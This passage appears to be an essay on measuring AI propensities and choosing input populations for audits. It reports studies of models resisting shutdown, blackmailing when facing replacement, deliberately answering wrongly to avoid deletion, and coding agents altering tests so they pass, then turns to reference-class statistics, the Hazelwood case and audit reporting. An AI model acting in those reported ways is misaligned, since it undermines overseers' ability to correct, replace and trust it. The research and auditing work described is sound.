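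Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the resistance in this environment came from unclear instructions about what should take precedence. They don't rule out a mild preference for staying on, but think the environment is too sensitive to wording to measure one. The model's written reasoning suggests a third explanation. The model wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle it had to solve in 33 percent of the noncompliant runs without an advance instruction, and in 89 percent of those with one, which were much rarer.

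Palisade also tried clearer instructions, but they didn't eliminate the resistance. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested Palisade's wording in their own setup, it worked less well than their own wording. The two groups' explanations are closer than these results suggest, since Palisade titled its 2026 paper *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*.

People still disagree about whether the task explanation is reassuring. In the comments on the DeepMind post, one critic cited instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals make the same intermediate steps useful, such as staying switched on. On this view, a model that resists shutdown to finish some math problems is already following the dangerous logic, and a clearer instruction only suppresses one instance of it. One of the researchers replied that a goal the model takes from its prompt is much easier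 to control than one it carries from context to context, because the prompt can also state what takes precedence.

The critic and the researcher both expected the model to keep resisting if it were given a general instruction to obey the user's intent, so testing this would not have settled their disagreement. The researcher thought the instruction would fail because the model couldn't tell what the user intended in such a strange situation. Another commenter cited Anthropic's blackmail experiments, in which most models still resorted to blackmail when they had no assigned goal and the only conflict was their planned replacement. An unfinished task is a less natural explanation there, though Anthropic suspected a mixture of self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the setup.

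### Changing who bears the cost

More recent experiments suggest that agents sometimes protect themselves and sometimes protect their work. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in 142 scenarios. In a typical scenario, a simulated person raises a problem, the agent learns from its tools that the solution would shut it down or restrict it, and the person leaves the decision to the agent. In 26.4 percent of 6,944 runs, the agent acted to prevent, delay or reverse the change. Zhang and colleagues call all of this self-preservation, whatever the reason, so the figure doesn't establish a motive. It also includes runs in which the agent handed the decision back to the person, which can be reasonable.

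Researchers changed one feature of a scenario at a time to investigate motives. When the agent faced restriction instead of deletion, cases in which it cited its own fate fell from 10 to 3 percent of runs, while those in which it cited the task stayed at 12 percent. When the work was less likely to fail without the agent, cases in which it cited the task roughly halved, and those in which it cited its own fate didn't change. A single motive would not easily explain both results. But an agent's stated reason may not be its real one, and the effects varied by model. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of any model, 64 percent, and none of the changes affected it much.

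Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of scenarios that call for the same decision but differ in whom it would harm. Agents deliberately gave wrong answers on a knowledge test in 24 percent of runs when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5 percent when it would not. That difference doesn't depend on what the agents said. Another pair suggests concern for other people. When a user asked a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory, it resisted in 10 percent of runs, but in 54 percent when the memory held a free clinic's only copy of its notes. Someone who ran only the clinic scenario could easily have taken the 54 percent as evidence of a survival drive.

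These results are compatible with the perfect compliance that Rajamanoharan and Nanda found. In their clearest instructions, they told the model exactly what to do, whereas the person in Zhang and colleagues' scenarios leaves the choice to the agent. A weak preference for staying on could influence the agent when it has a choice and have no visible effect when it has explicit instructions. But the two experiments also used different models, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference.

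Another way to separate motives is to keep the facts the same and change the model's role. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a new system's better performance justified replacing the old one. Each model judged the same data twice, once as the system in use and once as its possible replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of cases in which it opposed the upgrade in the first role and supported it in the second. The opposite combination was extremely rare, although random inconsistency would produce it just as often. But a model that argues for whichever side it has been assigned would also get a high score. An auditor could test for this by making the model a lawyer for one of the two systems, with nothing of its own at stake.

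### Twelve factors in eleven environments

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) varied many features of this kind at once in *Propensity Inference*, an April 2026 study from UK AISI. They collected 628,653 runs from 23 models in 11 environments. Each environment gives the model an opportunity for what they call unsanctioned behavior, such as hiding a message that recommends discontinuing the model, or failing to send an email the user asked for. They avoid the word "misaligned" because it suggests that the model's values differ from people's, when there are often other explanations for the behavior.

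They varied 12 factors independently, with a few exceptions where a factor didn't suit an environment. Six are strategic, meaning they affect what an agent pursuing a goal would gain or risk by misbehaving.

| Kind | Factor | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Goal instruction | Whether the system prompt gives the model a goal |
| Strategic | Goal conflict | Whether people in the scenario have conflicting goals |
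| Strategic | Threat | Whether the model faces replacement, a milder threat or none |
| Strategic | Oversight | Whether a person will review its actions |
| Strategic | Efficacy | Whether the misbehavior would achieve its purpose |
| Strategic | Reasoning privacy | Whether people can supposedly read its reasoning |
| Non-strategic | Anti-misalignment instruction | Whether the prompt forbids unwanted actions |
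| Non-strategic | Independence instruction | Whether it should act alone or consult people |
| Non-strategic | Reasoning instruction | How it should think about the task |
| Non-strategic | Filler | How much irrelevant material there is |
| Non-strategic | Date | When the scenario takes place |
| Non-strategic | Reasoning tag | What label marks its reasoning |

Järviniemi and colleagues measure how the rate of misbehavior changes with each factor because an absolute rate has too many possible explanations. If a model resists shutdown in a scenario that researchers designed to bring out resistance, it may have a general tendency toward self-preservation, or a carefully designed scenario might be able to push it into almost any behavior. Removing only the threat helps distinguish these explanations. A low rate is also ambiguous. A model that rarely interferes with shutdown programs may have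 little tendency toward self-preservation, or it may only have learned not to interfere with processes that people set up. In the second case, it might still protect itself from a threat that doesn't look like a shutdown.

The study's totals show that an absolute rate can depend heavily on the mix of environments. GPT-5 misbehaved in 678 of its 7,557 runs, or 9 percent. All 678 came from one environment, where it misbehaved in 30 percent of runs. In that environment, the model is compiling a review and should flag an incorrect automated decision. Weighting all 11 environments equally would lower the overall rate to 2.7 percent, and removing that one would lower it to zero. Järviniemi and colleagues note that some of the misbehavior there may be confusion about the task.

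They describe the effects with a logistic regression. If *P* is the probability that a given model misbehaves in a given environment, then

$$\ln \frac{P}{1-P} = b + c_1(F_1) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12}).$$

Here *b* is a baseline for that model and environment, $F_i$ is the setting of factor *i*, and $c_i$ is the effect of that setting. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, so each factor multiplies the odds. On this scale, a change from 1 to 2 percent is about as large as one from 33 to 50 percent, since both roughly double the odds. A change from 1 to 5 percent is much larger than one from 50 to 54 percent, although both are 4 percentage points.

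Strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of what the 12 factors explained, with most models between 30 and 70 percent. This share is a Shapley value with two players, the strategic and the non-strategic factors. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* acknowledges that a different choice of factors could have produced a different split. Järviniemi and colleagues found no clear trend in the share with model capability, though more capable models tended to respond more to goal conflict.

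Giving the model a goal raised the rate of misbehavior by a factor of about 1.5, as did adding a conflict with people's goals. In 92 percent of the cases where these factors clearly affected a single model in a single environment, they increased misbehavior. Instructions about unwanted actions and independence also had large effects. Whether the misbehavior would work made little difference, which is some evidence that the models weren't mainly calculating consequences. However, this information often appeared only in passing, while conflicts and threats took up several paragraphs, so the models may not have noticed it.

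The goal-conflict effect has a harmless explanation in the case where it was strongest, even though it looks like the best evidence of misaligned motives. In that case, a user asks the assistant to send an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips. The Claude 4.5 models almost always sent it when there was no goal conflict and often failed to when there was one. Järviniemi and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the models had often asked the user for clarification first. That counts as unsanctioned because the decision couldn't wait, but checking with the user is a sensible response to a conflict. An auditor could test whether this explains the effect by giving the user time to answer and seeing whether the model sends the email after the user confirms the request.

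According to UK AISI's summary, the results support the claim that earlier examples of misbehavior partly reflect genuine misalignment in those situations. But the paper states that the study gives no direct evidence on such questions, because the researchers never built and tested explicit models of what the AI systems believed or were trying to achieve. The paper's position is better supported, since a conflict between goals could increase misbehavior for several reasons, including that it makes the opportunity more noticeable.

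The study also has practical limits. Its 11 environments come from only six basic scenarios, and some models said they recognized they were being tested. The newest models it covers, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are also much weaker than those developers have released since.

Measuring changes still requires choosing an input population. The regression assumes that a factor multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever the other factors are. If that is false, the estimated effect is an average over the researchers' mix of inputs, in which 75 percent of runs had a goal conflict and 50 percent a threat of replacement. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that "there is no canonical choice of a sampling distribution", because even equal weights depend on which options someone wrote. They checked the fit for a few combinations of model and environment, and found that a regression with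 extra details about each scenario captured roughly half of the variation that any model of the inputs could have explained. The 12 factors alone often captured much less. The effects could therefore be quite different in another mix.

### Tuning inputs until a model misbehaves

In the first versions of these environments, the models typically didn't misbehave. Järviniemi and colleagues had to rewrite the scenarios, in some cases about a dozen times, to get misbehavior to study. They warn that this can lead to circular analysis, in which researchers tune a scenario until a model misbehaves and then treat the scenario's features as causes of the misbehavior.

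Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of runs whether or not it faces a threat. An auditor writes 30 versions of a scenario with a threat and runs each one 20 times. There is a 90 percent chance that the model will misbehave in three or more runs of at least one version, a rate of at least 15 percent. If the auditor picks the version with the highest rate and reruns it without the threat, the rate will probably fall to near 5 percent. Statisticians call this drop regression to the mean. The first rate was high only because the auditor picked the highest of 30, but the drop makes it look as if the threat had tripled the rate.

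Fresh runs of the chosen version would expose this mistake, but a related problem would remain. If the wording does affect the rate, a long search will end at a wording with an unusually high rate, and almost any further edit, including removing the threat, will lower it. The auditor should also make an unrelated edit of about the same size that leaves the threat in. If that lowers the rate just as much, the threat probably wasn't the cause.

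As a different precaution, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each rewrite on random combinations of the 12 factors and on randomly chosen models, aiming for rewrites that raised the average rate of misbehavior. This makes it less likely that a scenario works only with a threat or only for one model. But since three-quarters of the combinations included a goal conflict, the rewrites may have suited those combinations best and exaggerated the effect of the conflict. The researchers consider this a minor problem. They are less confident that the effects carry over to ordinary use, because they tuned every environment to produce misbehavior.

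### How finely to describe a goal

Philosophers have raised a more basic doubt about whether an AI system's goal is a matter of fact. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They start from a definition on which a system is directed toward a goal to the extent that we can predict its behavior by assuming it is optimizing for that goal. By this definition, a mouse that keeps moving toward the cheese in a maze is directed toward the cheese, while one that wanders at random is not.

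Rajcic and Søgaard's main objection concerns how finely to describe the goal. A mouse in a maze may be after this particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything that relieves its hunger. We can always add a condition to the goal, such as getting the cheese today, and the same behavior will often fit both versions. In some environments, behavior also can't show whether the mouse has a goal. If every path in the maze leads to the same place, a mouse trying to get there and one that is wandering do equally well. They conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness shows how well a system fits the framework used to model it, rather than a property of the system itself.

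Choosing different inputs answers part of this objection. Someone can replace the cheese with other food and see whether the mouse still comes. For the coding agent, "get the tests to pass" and "get the tests to pass without the developer noticing" lead to the same edit until the developer promises to read every change. If two descriptions predict the same behavior on every input in the target population, the auditor doesn't need to choose between them. If their predictions differ on some input in that population, an auditor who thinks of the difference can test it. A claim about a goal is then relative to an input population, much as Hájek made probability relative to a condition. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the list of possible conditions is endless, so some differences will always be untested.

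There is some evidence that attributing goals and propensities to models helps predict their behavior in new situations, which we might not expect if these existed only in an observer's description. Zhang and colleagues ranked models by self-preservation separately on 108 closely related scenarios and on 34 others. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.74, so models that in one set resisted changes to themselves more than other models did usually also did so in the other set. A correlation between rankings doesn't show that the rates of resistance carry over.

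The small gain in predicting correct answers, not misconduct, that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found on unfamiliar benchmarks appeared in 10 of 12 models. When the predictor had already seen other questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015 and not statistically significant. On another set of 360 questions, half of which the accompanying text didn't answer, adding only a label for how much overconfidence a good answer allows improved the average score by 0.016 to 0.019. Such labels describe the questions, so the results are only indirect evidence for the models' measured traits.

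This answers the practical worry that attributing a propensity is arbitrary, but it doesn't refute Rajcic and Søgaard. They accept that several descriptions of a goal can be equally valid if each predicts well, and that such measures can be useful tools. An auditor deciding whether to let an agent manage its own replacement needs a description that predicts what the agent will do, but doesn't need to know whether that description is the only correct one.

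The same problem arises in training. Inner alignment failure, a term from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, occurs when a model learns a different goal from the one its developers trained it for. If correct code passed the tests in every training task, "write correct code" and "pass the tests" earned the same reward, and the model could have learned either. A recent philosophical account treats this as a reference class problem. In training, the model learns to treat some situations as relevantly similar, and its goal suits that class. In deployment, it meets situations outside the class, and how its behavior departs from what the developers intended depends on the features it learned to rely on.

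This account suggests that a useful test would vary the features that were constant in training, such as whether the coding tests were correct. But "reference class" has a looser meaning here than in Venn's problem. Venn needed a class to give John Smith a probability, whereas here the model has learned the class and the auditor has to discover it by experiment.

### Matching claims about motives to evidence

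How much of this testing an auditor needs depends on the claim. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of evidence for research that describes AI failures in human terms such as deception or self-preservation. Behavioral evidence shows that a model does something at a certain rate under stated conditions. Functional evidence shows that the behavior reliably has a harmful effect in a plausible setting. Causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the behavior happens, through experiments that change the supposed cause and test other explanations. In their view, a claim about intent needs causal-mechanistic evidence, and researchers without it should make a weaker claim.

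The levels needn't be established in order, because a researcher can show what causes a behavior without first showing that it does harm. The causal level doesn't always require access to a model's internals, since the cause may be a feature of the prompt. The experiments by Rajamanoharan and Nanda are causal evidence for the narrow claim that unclear instructions caused noncompliance in one environment. Gupta and colleagues cite the shutdown dispute as an example of a missing control, because the original experiment couldn't distinguish self-preservation from unclear instructions or an incentive to finish the task. The *SurvAIval* figure of 26.4 percent is behavioral evidence, while the comparison of 24 and 5 percent on the knowledge test comes much closer to evidence about a motive.

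One objection is that waiting for evidence about motives could be dangerous. Companies have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels, and an AI system that really resists control could do far more harm than a false alarm. Gupta and colleagues reply that behavioral evidence can already justify monitoring, further investigation and incident reporting, as long as nobody presents it as proof of intent. A single log showing that the coding agent edited a test is reason enough to block its access to the test folder, whether it was cheating or had misread the description. A developer who wants to restore that access after retraining the agent needs to know which it was, because an agent that has learned to read descriptions more carefully may still cheat.

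## Rules for choosing the input population

A developer thinking of giving the coding agent access to the test folder again would like one figure for the risk, but the figure depends on the input population. Philosophers and statisticians have proposed rules for choosing a population based on the data. Lawyers, regulators and auditors more often start from the decision someone has to make or the harm someone wants to prevent.

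### The narrowest class with enough data

Reichenbach's rule, from 1949, is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Suppose the agent's logs contain 300 tasks with a failing test, and the agent altered the test in 30 of them, or 10 percent (95 percent interval, 7 to 14 percent). Eight of the 300 were date calculations, like the working-days task, and the agent altered the test in two of those, or 25 percent (95 percent interval, 3 to 65 percent). The date calculations are the narrower class, but an auditor who finds their interval too wide to be useful would use all 300 tasks. Reichenbach's rule doesn't set a maximum width for the interval.

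Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, adds that one should narrow a class only by relevant features, meaning those correlated with the outcome. So it makes sense to single out tasks with a failing test, but presumably not tasks whose file name starts with a vowel.

The rule gives no answer in cases like that of Venn's consumptive Englishman, where two classes have different rates and there are no data on their overlap. In an example Franklin quotes, 99 percent of Texans and 1 percent of philosophers are millionaires, and Jones is a Texan philosopher. Franklin calls this problem unsolved. Reichenbach thought that the only way forward was to collect data on the overlap, according to Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*. Thorn proposes combining the two rates, $r_1$ and $r_2$, into

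$$\frac{r_1 r_2}{r_1 r_2 + (1-r_1)(1-r_2)}.$$

The formula comes from pairing each Texan with each philosopher and keeping only the pairs in which both are millionaires or neither is. Jones paired with himself is one of the pairs kept. Both members are millionaires in half of these pairs, so Thorn would give Jones a 50 percent chance of being a millionaire.

The formula could badly mislead an audit because it leaves out the overall rate. Suppose the agent alters tests in 1 percent of all tasks, but in 10 percent of tasks with a failing test and 10 percent of tasks with a deadline. For tasks with both features, the formula gives 1.2 percent, although each feature alone raises the rate tenfold. If the two features were independent among tasks where the agent alters a test, and also among the other tasks, the rate would be 55 percent. It is usually easy to write and run tasks with both features,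 so an auditor doesn't have to rely on either calculation.

If an auditor can rerun the model, the narrowest class the rule allows is a single input, which may reveal very little about the next developer's request. The rule works better when the auditor applies it to what is known about future requests, such as that they will all involve a failing test. But the auditor then has to decide on the target population first.

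### A class that nothing relevant divides

Wesley Salmon required a reference class to be homogeneous, meaning that no further relevant factor divides it into parts with different rates. Among homogeneous classes he preferred the broadest. Suppose again that the agent alters tests on half of the tasks whose tests contradict the description and on 1 in 1,000 of the others. Last month's tasks are then not a homogeneous class, and an auditor following Salmon would report the two rates separately. The working-days task belongs to the second group because its test was correct. Since the agent altered that test anyway, the auditor might suspect that another factor, such as the demand that all tests pass, divides the second group too.

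This search may have no natural end. In *Comments on 'Hempel's ambiguity' by J. Alberto Coffa*, Salmon (1974) discusses Coffa's objection that a class is homogeneous only in the trivial cases where all or none of its members have the property. Language models provide an almost literal example. The software that runs them usually picks words using pseudo-random numbers calculated from a starting number called the seed. If everything else in the computation repeats exactly, dividing the runs of one input by seed leaves only classes in which the agent always alters the test or never does.

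An auditor can reasonably ignore the seed, because nobody can predict a seed's effect without running the model. Homogeneity is a more useful standard if it covers only factors that someone could use to predict the outcome beforehand. Even then, an auditor cannot confirm it. Roth and Tolbert (2025) point out in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* that Salmon's condition covers every possible way of dividing the class, which no finite amount of data can check. Testing many factors also produces false divisions. An auditor who tests 20 irrelevant and independent factors at the usual 5 percent level has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one that seems to matter. An auditor can, however, show that no factor on a stated list changed the rate by more than, say, 5 percentage points.

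### Scoring rival proposals

In court, each side proposes the class that suits it. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, imagines a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and has to show that the spill doubled her risk. She wants a low background risk, so she compares herself with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer. The defendant prefers to compare her with other smokers. Cheng argues that a class that is too narrow is the same thing as an overfitted statistical model, and that courts can therefore score the two proposals with the criteria statisticians use to compare models. One of these is Akaike's information criterion,

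$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L,$$

where *k* is the number of quantities estimated from the data and *L* is the probability that the fitted model gives to the data. A lower score is better, so an extra quantity has to improve the fit enough to pay for itself.

Suppose the agent's vendor wants to report a single rate for all tasks with a failing test, while a customer wants separate rates for requests that demand that the tests pass and requests that don't. In the data, the agent altered 14 of 100 tests when the request contained the demand and 6 of 100 when it didn't. Two rates have a lower AIC than one (130.4 versus 132.0), so the customer's choice is better by this measure. The estimated rate for a request that contains the demand, like the working-days one, is then 14 percent instead of 10.

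Franklin agrees that Cheng's approach is workable but notes that statisticians have other, equally credible methods and disagree about the theory behind them. The choice of method can change the result. The Bayesian information criterion, also standard, replaces the 2 in 2*k* with the logarithm of the number of cases, here 5.3. It gives 135.3 for one rate and 137.0 for two, so the comparison now favors the vendor's single rate. The difference matters to a developer with a limit of 12 percent, but not to one who would accept any rate below 20 percent.

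Cheng doesn't claim that these criteria find the best possible class, which nobody knows how to do. A court only has to choose the better of two proposals, but in many audits the company proposes a population and no opponent proposes another. The criteria also help an auditor group tasks, but they don't determine how common each group will be. If 90 percent of next year's requests contain the demand, the customer's two rates imply an overall rate of 13.2 percent, compared with 10 percent in the data, where half the requests contain it.

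### When people agree on the question but not the population

Stating the question first resolved many conflicts between feature attributions, and it helps with rates too. Someone may need the agent's rate over all tasks or only over those with a failing test, depending on the decision they face. No statistical criterion can determine which rate they need. But people can agree on the question and still disagree about the population, as they did in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977).

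The federal government accused Hazelwood, a school district in suburban St. Louis, of discriminating against Black teachers. The trial court compared the district's teachers with its pupils, about 2 percent of whom were Black, and ruled for the district. The Supreme Court rejected that comparison because teaching requires qualifications that most people lack. It held that the district's teachers should be compared with qualified teachers in the area where Hazelwood could recruit. The government thought this area included the city of St. Louis. Hazelwood wanted to count only the surrounding county, arguing that the city's effort to maintain a half-Black teaching staff distorted the figures.

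Over the two school years after the law began to cover public employers, Hazelwood hired 405 teachers, of whom 15 (3.7 percent) were Black.

| Comparison population | Black teachers | Expected among 405 hires | Gap from the actual 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City and county | 15.4% | 62 | More than 6 standard deviations |
| County alone | 5.7% | 23 | Less than 2 standard deviations |

The standard deviation here measures how much the number of Black hires would vary by chance if the district hired without regard to race. The Court had earlier treated a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as grounds for suspicion. The hiring figures were therefore strong evidence against Hazelwood in one comparison and weak evidence in the other.

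Counting all teachers instead of new ones also changed the result. If Hazelwood's share of Black teachers had matched the county's 5.7 percent, it would have had about 63 in 1972–73. It had 16, a gap of more than six standard deviations. But Hazelwood had hired many of its teachers before the law applied to it, so the gap could reflect hiring that the law didn't yet cover.

The U.S. Supreme Court did not choose between 15.4 and 5.7 percent, and suggested that a figure in between might be most accurate. It sent the case back to the trial court to settle factual questions, such as whether the city's policy had drawn away teachers who would otherwise have applied to Hazelwood. Justice Stevens dissented because he thought the existing evidence was enough. He noted that a third of the teachers Hazelwood hired had been living in the city, and that the district had hired fewer Black teachers than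 would be expected even from the county figure of 5.7 percent.

The trial court might not have needed a precise figure. By the same calculation, the gap exceeds two standard deviations if the comparison figure is above about 6.1 percent, and three if it is above about 7.7 percent. Hazelwood's argument about its recent hiring therefore depended on excluding the city almost completely. Agreeing on the question left open which population to use, but it made the dispute about where teachers live and want to work, which people can investigate.

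### The deployment population

A natural rule for claims about what a model will do in use is to test it on the inputs it will receive in use. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) defend a version of this rule in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*. They argue that evidence should come from the level the claim concerns, whether that is single responses, whole conversations or a system in its workplace. For the coding agent, this means testing on the company's own tasks, with its system prompt and tools.

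Their experiment suggests that auditors can't easily correct for a difference in instructions. They tested three models under four sets of instructions and scored how well each model helped users check its answers, on a scale from 0 to 2. Instructions to support checking raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score from 0.42 to 2.00 but left GPT-4o's at 0.33. An auditor who used the effect measured on one of these models to correct the other's score would have been far off.

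Vishwarupe and colleagues say auditors can run all models under the same fixed instructions, in reply to the common objection that every deployment is different and so their results can't be compared. This makes the models comparable only under those instructions, which may not match any customer's. A new model also has no deployment to sample from, and its predecessor's traffic is an imperfect substitute.

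New York City law generally requires bias audits of hiring software to use data from real use of the tool. Employers there may not use an automated tool to screen applicants unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group to get an impact ratio. An employer may rely on test data only if there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, and the published summary must then explain why and describe how the test data was generated.

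The rule still leaves employers a choice of population. An employer with enough data of its own may use that data alone or rely on an audit that pools data from several employers, as long as it contributes its own. Suppose a tool selects 40 of an employer's 200 female applicants and 80 of its 200 male applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.5. Other employers contribute data on 1,800 women and 1,800 men, and the tool selects 40 percent of each group. The pooled selection rates are then 38 percent for women and 40 percent for men, for a ratio of 0.95. The pooled ratio describes the tool fairly well across all these employers, but it hides the disparity among the first employer's applicants.

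The auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2 percent of the data, but the summary must justify the omission and state the category's size and selection rate. In the department's own example, with 2,571 applicants, the lowest ratio for any combination of sex and race is 0.789, for Native American women. That group has only 17 applicants, so the auditor could omit its ratio. The lowest remaining ratio would be 0.806, for Black men. The omission would remove the only ratio below 0.8, which US federal guidelines generally treat as a sign of adverse impact.

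Omitting the 17 women is statistically reasonable because the tool selected 7 of them, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90. But if every audit omits this group, nobody will learn whether the tool treats its members worse. Pooling data across employers helps because it can increase the sample from 17 women to several hundred. Pooled data can therefore be the best available for judging how the tool treats a small group, even when it is too broad for judging one employer.

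### A search for the worst inputs

Averages are less useful to a developer who can't tolerate a single altered test. For that developer, the auditor can search for the tasks on which the agent is most likely to misbehave, instead of sampling typical ones. Many tests for dangerous capabilities already work roughly this way. If evaluators try hard to get a model to do something dangerous and fail, they conclude that the model probably can't do it.

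Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that this conclusion assumes the evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm, chosen test tasks that a dangerous model could not fail, and drawn out the model's full abilities. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, in part because evaluators can get advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. They see no way to justify the assumptions at present for an AI system acting on its own, because it might find routes to harm that no person has thought of or deliberately do badly on the tests.

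The search also needs limits. If any input is allowed, the auditor can write "change the test so that it passes", and the agent will and should do so. A useful search covers only tasks that might come up in practice and on which altering a test would be wrong. The auditor still has to choose a population, but this is easier than choosing one for an average, because the auditor only has to decide which tasks to include, not how common each one is.

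### Predictions that hold for many groups at once

Instead of choosing one reference class, Roth and Tolbert propose making predictions that fit the statistics of many classes at once. Let *p*(*x*) be a predictor's estimate of the probability that the agent will alter a test on task *x*, and let *f*(*x*) be the true probability. The predictor is consistent with a group *S* if its average prediction there is close to the true rate:

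$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}[p(x) \mid x \in S] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid x \in S]\,\Big| \le \epsilon.$$

A predictor is multicalibrated with respect to a list of groups if it is consistent with every group on the list. The groups could include tasks with a failing test, date calculations, short requests, and all the tasks to which the predictor gives a probability of 20 percent. Groups may overlap. For example, the working-days task belongs to several of these groups but gets only one prediction.

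The auditor builds such a predictor through repeated corrections. Whenever the average prediction for some group is off by $\Delta$, the auditor shifts every prediction in that group by $\Delta$ to correct it. If the group contains a share $\mu$ of all tasks, this reduces the predictor's average squared error by at least $\mu\Delta^2$. A correction may make the average prediction for another group wrong, so that group may need correcting again. But the squared error falls with every correction and can't go below zero, so the process has to end.

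Two predictors can both be consistent with every group on the list and still disagree about many tasks. Roth and Tolbert propose treating the tasks on which the predictors disagree as a new group. Suppose that for short requests with a failing test, predictor A gives a 30 percent chance that the agent alters the test, predictor B gives 10 percent, and the two agree elsewhere. The auditor runs 500 tasks of this kind, and the agent alters the test in 60 of them, or 12 percent. A is 18 points too high and B is 2 points too low. Lowering A's predictions for these tasks by 18 points makes A more accurate and leaves the predictors only 2 points apart.

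This works whatever the agent does, because two predictions 20 points apart can't both be within 10 points of the true rate. If A is higher on some tasks and lower on others, the auditor has to separate the tasks into those two groups, since the differences could otherwise cancel.

The amount of data required depends on how closely the predictors should agree, not on how many features describe a task. Suppose two predictors start with squared errors of at most 0.1 and should end up agreeing to within 5 points on 95 percent of tasks. Roth and Tolbert estimate that this takes about 800 rounds of correction and 34,000 examples, ignoring constant factors. They also reject Oliver Buchholz's suggestion that neural networks can overcome the reference class problem by themselves, because equally accurate networks often disagree about individual cases. They think someone has to find and correct those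 disagreements.

Roth and Tolbert accept that their method doesn't settle individual cases. The working-days task could be among the 5 percent on which the predictors still disagree, and even where they agree, both can be wrong. If the agent always alters the test on 12 of 100 tasks and never on the other 88, a prediction of 12 percent for every task matches the overall rate but is wrong for each task. The auditor still has to rerun the working-days task to get its rate.

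The method also does not help with groups too rare to sample. A random sample of 34,000 tasks will probably contain none from a group that makes up 1 in 100,000 tasks, so there would be nothing to check the predictions against.

The guarantee also holds only for the population the examples came from. But a predictor that is consistent with each of several separate groups is easier to adapt to a new population, because the auditor can reweight its group averages like any other measured rates.

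### What an audit report should state

Each of these rules leaves choices to the auditor, so readers need to know what the auditor chose. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and want outside experts to review them. Vishwarupe and colleagues ask for a statement of which deployed configurations the evidence supports. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection requires employers to publish the source of their data, the number of applicants in each category, and the number left out because their sex or race was unknown.

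An audit report on the coding agent could include the following, with invented figures:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Target population | All coding tasks that the company's developers will give the agent next year, with its current system prompt |
| Tested population | 2,000 tasks from last quarter's logs, 20 of them with contradictory tests, and 400 more tasks with contradictory tests that the auditor wrote |
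| Who drew the sample | The auditor, at random, after the company had removed 150 confidential tasks |
| What the auditor fixed in advance | The definition of altering a test, the two groups of tasks, and a limit of 1 percent on the overall rate |
| How the conclusion moves | The estimated rate is 0.6 percent, and it would exceed the limit if more than 1.8 percent of tasks had contradictory tests |

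The last row again uses rates of one half for tasks with contradictory tests and 1 in 1,000 for the others. It omits sampling error, which a real report should include. For a local explanation, a plot of the attributions over a range of neighborhoods would serve the same purpose.

Who drew the sample matters because a company that chooses the tasks can choose easy ones. The 150 confidential tasks may make little difference, but if they all come from the company's oldest and messiest project, the estimate could be far too low. Fixing the groups and the limit in advance stops the auditor from trying one population after another until the agent passes. An auditor who finds partway through that the groups make no sense should be able to change them, as long as the report includes the results for both versions.

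One objection is that a decision-maker needs a verdict, which a report with six rates for six populations doesn't provide. Such a report may even make the decision harder, since a vendor can quote the lowest rate and a critic the highest. Judges face the same difficulty when each side presents statistics that are correct for a different reference class.

The objection is valid against a report that only lists rates. It is weaker if the auditor names one population in advance as the basis for the verdict and uses the others to show what would overturn it. In the example, the agent passes, and a reader who doubts this needs to check only one figure, the share of tasks with contradictory tests. In *Hazelwood*, the corresponding figure was a Black share of about 6 to 8 percent in the comparison population. The auditor can leave out alternative populations that nobody would seriously defend and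 cover those that don't change the verdict in a sentence.

When defensible populations fall on both sides of the limit, the evidence doesn't support a single verdict, but someone still has to decide what to do in the meantime. Barnett and Thiergart would halt development of high-risk systems whose developers can't justify their assumptions. This rule always produces a decision, but it would also stop some safe systems. For the coding agent, caution has a much smaller downside. If the company is about to take over an old project with many outdated tests and can't tell whether the share of contradictory tests will stay below 1.8 percent, it can keep the test folder locked until it has looked through a sample of the tests.
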